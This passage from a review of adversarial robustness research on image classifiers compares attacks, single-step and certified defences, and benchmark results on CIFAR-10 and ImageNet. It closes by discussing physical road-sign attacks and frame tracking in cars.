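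The researchers tested the attack on ten CIFAR-10 defences, at a bound of about 8/255. A single run lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 5.4 points more than 100-step PGD did. For a large TRADES model, accuracy was 55.60% under PGD and 53.29% under the new attack. The attack lowered accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.1 points more than FAB, the strongest of the other attacks in single runs, but FAB needed about six times as much computation.

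Most of the attack's gain over PGD comes from replacing the usual loss with the margin. In a breakdown on the TRADES model, this change accounted for 1.67 of the 2.32 points, while the guiding term, its decay and a different random start supplied the other 0.65. None of the ten defences collapsed under the attack, but it showed that published scores were a few points too high. It is best seen as a more accurate measuring tool that needs fairly little compute.

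The team also used the guiding term in both the attack and the training loss of a single-step defence, Guided Adversarial Training. Replacing the guided attack with a standard one lowered accuracy under the strongest test from 47.30% to 44.21%, and replacing the guided training loss with a standard one lowered it to 32.29%.

The strongest test was AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020 and which the public leaderboard RobustBench uses. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. FAB searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. Square uses no gradients and instead tries changes to the image and observes the model's output. An image counts as correct only if all four attacks fail on it.

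The Square attack is especially useful here because gradient masking does not stop it. On MNIST, Sriramanan and colleagues tested an earlier single-step defence that adds a random start to FGSM and stops training early. It kept 91.37% accuracy under 500-step PGD but only 79.66% under Square.

The table compares Guided Adversarial Training with two multi-step methods on ResNet-18, a smaller network than the one in the dropout study. The figures are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10.

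| Training method | Clean | PGD, 500 steps | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided Adversarial Training | 80.49 | 53.08 | 47.30 |
| PGD | 82.67 | 46.96 | 44.57 |
| TRADES | 81.73 | 52.16 | 48.75 |

Under PGD, the lab's single-step method beats both multi-step methods, PGD training and TRADES. Under AutoAttack, its lead over PGD training shrinks from 6.1 points to 2.7, and it falls behind TRADES. The published result may also be slightly high by chance, because six reruns scored between 51.70% and 52.35% under 100-step PGD, all below the published 53.08%. Even so, the defence withstood a much harder test than the one used for the gray-box score.

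### What outside tests found

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty training methods, most of them designed to need little compute, and ran each three times under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, Guided Adversarial Training reached 85.10% clean accuracy and 49.15% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figure is higher than the lab's own, but the benchmark adds two general improvements, weight averaging and label smoothing, so this is not an exact replication. It is still good evidence that the method's robustness is real. PGD training with weight averaging scored 50.49% under AutoAttack but took about 2.4 times as long as Guided Adversarial Training.

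Guided Adversarial Training did worse on harder datasets. In the benchmark results that Pan reproduces, it scored 22.06% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-100, compared with 26.90% for PGD training with weight averaging. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 11.33% and 19.77%. Poor settings may explain part of this gap, because Pan found that a related penalty, from a later method by Babu's lab, ruined robustness on both datasets at the strength used for CIFAR-10 but worked again at a lower strength. Pan co-developed several of the competing methods in the benchmark, although the code and results are public.

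The outside evidence for dropout scheduling is weaker. *Fast Propagation is Better* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists its accuracy as 45.08% under 50-step PGD and 43.17% under AutoAttack, both close to the lab's 45.66% under PGD. But the paper also lists the same clean accuracy as the lab, 82.01%, even though its table is for ResNet-18 and the lab used the much larger WideResNet-28-10. Jia, Li and colleagues may have copied that number from the original paper, so it is unclear which of the listed figures are new measurements.

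Jia and colleagues also show how much robustness depends on when training stops. For FGSM training with a random start, the best checkpoint scored 37.07% under AutoAttack and the last one 0.00%. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a way to prevent this collapse, but reports that the method still collapsed late in training on CIFAR-100 at one setting. The published score was unaffected because the chosen checkpoint came from before the collapse.

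ELLE, which Elias Abad Rocamora and colleagues proposed in 2024 to overcome catastrophic overfitting, is an even clearer failure in the benchmark. In Pan and Yao's CIFAR-10 runs, its accuracy averaged 47.19% under 50-step PGD but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce that AutoAttack average and spread. If that is what happened, the collapsed run would still have scored roughly 37% under 50-step PGD. The 50-step attack would then have made a nearly defenceless model look moderately robust, whether the fault lay in ELLE itself or in the benchmark's version of it.

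## What robust training costs and what it leaves unprotected

Even a defended network that withstands AutoAttack takes longer to train than an ordinary one and makes more mistakes on unaltered images. It also resists mainly perturbations of the kind and size used in training. Babu's lab published five papers between 2020 and 2023, each aimed at reducing at least one of these drawbacks.

### Computing time

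The attack takes up most of the time in adversarial training, so the simplest saving is to leave it out. Addepalli, Vivek and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes*, tried this. They make a coarse copy of each training image, with pixel values rounded to levels 32 apart, and penalise the network for responding differently to the copy:

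Loss = L(θ, x, y) + λ · ‖g(x) − g(q(x))‖²

Here g gives the network's scores for each class, q(x) is the coarse copy, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Before rounding, the method randomly shifts each pixel by up to 8 in either direction, so a value of 100 becomes 112 three times out of four and 80 otherwise. A network that gives nearly the same scores for both versions can't depend much on the fine differences in pixel value that small perturbations introduce.

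On CIFAR-10, one epoch with the researchers' method took 69 seconds, compared with 258 for PGD training and 40 for normal training. Clean accuracy was about the same as with PGD training (82.4% and 82.7%), but accuracy under 1,000-step PGD was 34.4%, against 47.0% for PGD training. The researchers call their results comparable to those of adversarial training, which overstates them given this 12.6-point gap.

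They motivate the method with human vision, which registers coarse structure before detail, but most of the benefit seems to come from penalising the response to small changes of any kind. When they replaced the coarse copy with one that had random noise added, robust accuracy was still 31.9%. The robustness looks real, since repeating a 50-step PGD attack from 1,000 random starting points lowered accuracy on a sample of images only from 35.6% to 34.9%.

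The lab made more progress by keeping the attack in training but reducing it to one step. The paper behind Addepalli's TrustML talk introduces one such method, Nuclear-Norm Adversarial Training (NuAT). The lab's method from the year before, Guided Adversarial Training, penalised changes in the output separately for each image. The researchers came to think this smoothed the network too much, and NuAT instead penalises the changes across a whole batch of images together.

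The penalty is the nuclear norm of a matrix with one row per image and one column per class. Each entry is the amount by which the attack changes that class's score for that image. The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure its size along independent directions.

If an attack raises the score for "dog" by 3 on both images in a batch of two, the matrix of score changes has one non-zero singular value, √18, so its nuclear norm is about 4.2. If the attack instead raises "dog" by 3 on one image and "deer" by 3 on the other, the singular values are 3 and 3, and the norm is 6. A penalty on the sum of squared changes would be 18 in both cases. An attack that maximises the nuclear norm therefore pushes images towards a wider range of wrong classes. Training then minimises the same norm, which penalises scattered changes more than changes the images share.

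For each batch, NuAT adds random noise to the images and takes a single gradient step. It includes the nuclear norm in the attack's loss only in every other batch, because alternating between two attacks gives more varied training images. A two-step version, NuAT2-WA, takes its first step on a running average of the weights, which has a smoother loss surface. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10 for WideResNet-34-10. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) disturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training.

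| Training method | Attack steps | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM with random start | 1 | 30 | 82.05 | 43.10 |
| Guided Adversarial Training | 1 | 85 | 85.17 | 50.12 |
| NuAT with weight averaging | 1 | 50 | 85.29 | 53.36 |
| NuAT2-WA | 2 | 80 | 86.32 | 54.76 |
| PGD | 10 | 200 | 86.07 | 52.19 |
| TRADES | 10 | 110 | 85.48 | 53.80 |
| AWP | 11 | 200 | 85.36 | 56.17 |

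NuAT2-WA beat PGD training and TRADES on both measures. It came within 1.4 points of AWP's robust accuracy with an eighth of the computation. Part of that saving comes from training for 80 epochs instead of AWP's 200, so the saving per epoch is smaller. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (Addepalli, Jain and Babu, 2022) reports a later comparison on ResNet-18, in which a two-step method took 95 seconds per epoch and its ten-step counterpart took 228.

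Single-step NuAT also becomes unstable when large networks train for a long time. To counter this, the lab monitors the loss on clean images and switches to two-step attacks if it drops suddenly. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof that gradient masking is absent.

Other researchers have had to retune NuAT. *SORA* (2026), a later study of fast adversarial training, reports that the penalty strength that works for about ten classes causes training to collapse on datasets with more classes, so it uses a quarter of that strength for them. This agrees with Pan's finding for the same kind of penalty. The lab trained NuAT successfully on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so the method can work at that scale, but anyone who has to try several settings first will save less time than the published figures suggest.

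### Clean accuracy

A toy task shows why robustness can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues devised the task, and *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, 2022) uses it in its analysis. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label most of the time, say 90%. There are also many weak features, say 10,000, that each correlate only slightly with the label. Each weak feature has an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1.

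The average of all the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time, and a normal classifier will rely on it. An attacker who may shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the weak features' correlation with the label, and the classifier is then wrong 99.87% of the time. A shift that small can't flip the strong feature, whose value is +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 90% accurate with or without the attack, almost 10 points below the normal classifier's accuracy on clean data. This trade-off between accuracy and robustness need not hold for real images, and some researchers argue that better training can remove most of it.

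In practice, robust models still have lower clean accuracy than ordinary models. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 robust models on RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary model with the same architecture was available, the robust model scored lower by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255, and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, although the last figure rests on only ten models. Bunzel's headline gaps are larger, up to 29.5 points, because each robust model is compared with the best ordinary model of any design. The same-architecture comparison is a better measure of how much robust training reduces clean accuracy.

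Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often attacks occur. In the lab's bit-plane paper, a normally trained network had 92.3% clean accuracy and 0% under PGD, while the PGD-trained network had 82.7% and 47.0%. If an attacker alters a share s of all images, the two networks make equally many mistakes when

s = (92.3 − 82.7) / [(92.3 − 82.7) + (47.0 − 0)] ≈ 0.17

The normal network makes fewer mistakes overall if less than about 17% of inputs are attacked, and most products probably face attacks far less often than that. But this calculation counts all mistakes as equally bad, and a company may reasonably accept many small errors to prevent one that an attacker chose for its consequences.

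In the 2022 augmentation paper, Babu's lab tried to recover some of the lost accuracy with more varied training images. Strong random changes to colour, contrast and sharpness help ordinary training, but they didn't help adversarial training. On ResNet-18, using AutoAugment, a standard set of such changes, barely changed clean accuracy (82.41% to 82.54%) and lowered robust accuracy from 50.00% to 48.11%. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that the changes make the low-level statistics of the training images too different from those of the test images, and that a small network can't handle both the variety and the attacks.

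Their method, DAJAT, trains on a lightly altered version of each image and one or more strongly altered ones. It uses separate batch-normalisation layers, which rescale a network's activations, for the light and strong versions. It also penalises different outputs for versions of the same image. At test time, the network uses only the batch-normalisation layers for lightly altered images. When the light and strong versions shared these layers in training, robust accuracy fell from 51.81% to 43.57%.

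To offset the computation added by the extra images, DAJAT uses two attack steps instead of ten and raises the perturbation bound gradually during training. With two strongly altered versions per image, it reached 85.99% clean accuracy and 51.48% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 80.47% and 49.87% for AWP combined with TRADES, which took about the same time per epoch. On CIFAR-100, the gain in clean accuracy was 8 points. A normal ResNet-18 reached 92.3% on CIFAR-10 in the bit-plane paper, so DAJAT closed nearly half of the clean-accuracy gap between AWP with TRADES and normal training, although the training set-ups differed.

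### How far robust accuracy has risen since

All these robust accuracies are now well below the best published ones. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 track rose from 44% to 71% in six years. They also find that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training, and that some of the best techniques are hard to reproduce exactly. Adding computation alone is therefore an inefficient way to close the remaining gap.

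According to Bunzel in July 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model reached 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% clean accuracy. That model is much larger than any the lab used. The best ImageNet model reached 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 78.80% clean accuracy. In 2021, NuAT reached 35.42% at the same bound, measured with the lab's own guided attack. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these figures may understate what is now possible.

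These figures would still be poor for a safety system. An attacker who stays within the bound can make the best CIFAR-10 model misclassify at least a quarter of the test images. The ImageNet model misclassifies more than a third under perturbations limited to half that size.

### Attacks outside the training bound

Training at 8/255 gives limited protection at 16/255, and simply training at the larger bound can give worse results. Addepalli and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the 2020 guided attack. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

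| Training method | Bound in training | Clean | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 80.53 | 49.63 | 19.27 |
| TRADES | 16/255 | 75.30 | 35.64 | 10.10 |
| PGD | 8/255 | 81.12 | 49.03 | 15.77 |
| PGD | 16/255 | 64.93 | 46.66 | 26.73 |

Doubling the bound helped PGD training against larger attacks, but cost 16 points of clean accuracy. TRADES did worse on every measure.

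The researchers explain this with the Oracle label, the label a person would give the altered image. At 8/255, a small CIFAR-10 photograph looks unchanged. At 32/255, an attack can often change the image enough that a person would label it differently. At 16/255, both kinds of image occur. An attack on a frog may produce an image that looks partly like a deer, but standard adversarial training still labels it "frog". The network is then trained on contradictory examples of what frogs and deer look like.

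Their defence, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, handles the two kinds differently. It trains in the usual way up to three quarters of the maximum bound. After that, it alternates between two types of batch:

1. For perturbations that may change what a person sees, the training target is a mixture of the network's output on the clean image and its output on a strongly perturbed one. The network may therefore become less sure that the frog is a frog.
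2. For perturbations that should leave the image looking the same, the attack maximises the loss minus a measure of visual difference called LPIPS. The target is the network's output on the clean image.

On WideResNet-34-10, the method matched AWP's clean accuracy of 85.3% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 from 56.17% to 58.04%. At 16/255, accuracy rose from 30.87% to 35.31%. On ResNet-18, training took about as long as with AWP, slightly over seven hours on one GPU.

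The 35.31% accuracy at 16/255 is probably too high. The test combines Square and Ray-S, two attacks that use no gradients, because their perturbations tend not to change what a person sees. But they may miss damaging perturbations that also leave the image recognisable. Accuracy under AutoAttack at the same bound was 26.57%, though some of the successful attacks may have changed the object in the image, which would make that figure too low.

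Only human labels for the altered images could settle this, and the researchers considered collecting them impractical, so they used the network's own output instead during training. That substitute may be unreliable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined 21 robust ImageNet classifiers and found that robustness does not guarantee that a model categorizes images as people do.

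The lab also noticed that low-contrast images change their apparent meaning at smaller perturbation bounds than high-contrast ones. A fixed bound such as 8/255 is therefore only a rough measure of which changes people can't see.

The bound is also narrow because it limits only the largest change to any pixel, while an attacker may prefer to change a few pixels a lot. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues, 2023) addresses two other limits at once: ℓ₁, the sum of the sizes of all changes, and ℓ₂, the square root of the sum of their squares.

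They use randomised smoothing, which gives a guarantee instead of a score under a particular attack. The standard procedure classifies 100,000 noisy copies of an image and outputs the most common label. If that label's true share is at least p with high confidence, and p is above one half, no perturbation with an ℓ₂ size below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed output. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. An attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly can move each value by only about 3 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. One who concentrates it can move a single value by 163. The guarantee covers both cases, but it falls well short of covering every perturbation at 8/255.

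Gaussian noise gives the best guarantees for ℓ₂ and uniform noise for ℓ₁. Nandi and colleagues run the procedure with both. If the labels agree, they keep the larger radius for each limit, and if the labels conflict, they give no guarantee. They also train the network on the sum of the two kinds of noise. Compared with the best earlier method they tested, the average guaranteed radius at about 60% clean accuracy rose from 0.734 to 0.783 for ℓ₁ and from 0.734 to 0.742 for ℓ₂. The gains are modest, and at about 71% clean accuracy the ℓ₂ radius fell slightly. The researchers regard guarantees as potentially crucial for uses such as autonomous driving, but a procedure that needs 100,000 or more classifications per image would probably be too slow for live video.

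Models do much worse against many kinds of attack than their usual scores suggest. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a benchmark called MultiRobustBench tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing. Some of those strengths may be unrealistic, but a good score at one bound is still weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who can choose another method.

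### From altered files to cameras

The attacks in all five papers feed altered pixel values directly into one classifier, so they do not test Babu's warning about road signs. In a car, software must first find the sign in the camera's picture before a classifier can label it. Having to alter the sign itself instead of the image file both helps and hinders attackers.

Faint noise is harder to use on a printed road sign, because the printer, the lighting or the lens can easily obscure a change of 8 units out of 255. The sign also becomes three times as wide in the image as a car goes from 60 metres away to 20, so the camera samples the pattern differently in every frame.

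But someone who can touch the sign doesn't have to stay within the bound. A black sticker on a white background can change pixel values by 200 or more over a small area. Robust accuracy at 8/255 or 16/255 does not measure protection against such changes.

The lab's papers come closest to camera conditions in a test on common corruptions, such as blur and noise, that no attacker has optimised. A longer training run of DAJAT on WideResNet-34-10 scored 88.71% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 80.12% on corrupted ones, while AWP combined with TRADES scored 85.36% and 75.83%. The more varied training images therefore also helped with ordinary disturbances, but even the DAJAT network lost more than 8 points on the corrupted images.

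Tracking over time matters as much as the classifier's accuracy on one image. Suppose a camera records a sign in 20 frames and an attack has a 40% chance of making the classifier misread each frame, independently of the others. A system that follows the majority of frames will misread the sign about 13% of the time. If the system remembers a stop sign after one correct reading, an attack can hide the sign only by succeeding in all 20 frames, which is practically impossible. But the same rule makes a false stop sign very easy to plant, because one misreading is enough and at least one is almost certain.

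Real frames are not independent, because the same sticker appears in all of them under similar light, so differences between actual systems would be less extreme. A second sensor or a map can contradict the camera, but this helps only if the software gives that source enough weight. Two cars with identical classifiers could therefore respond very differently to the same altered sign, and only tests of the complete system would reveal the difference.
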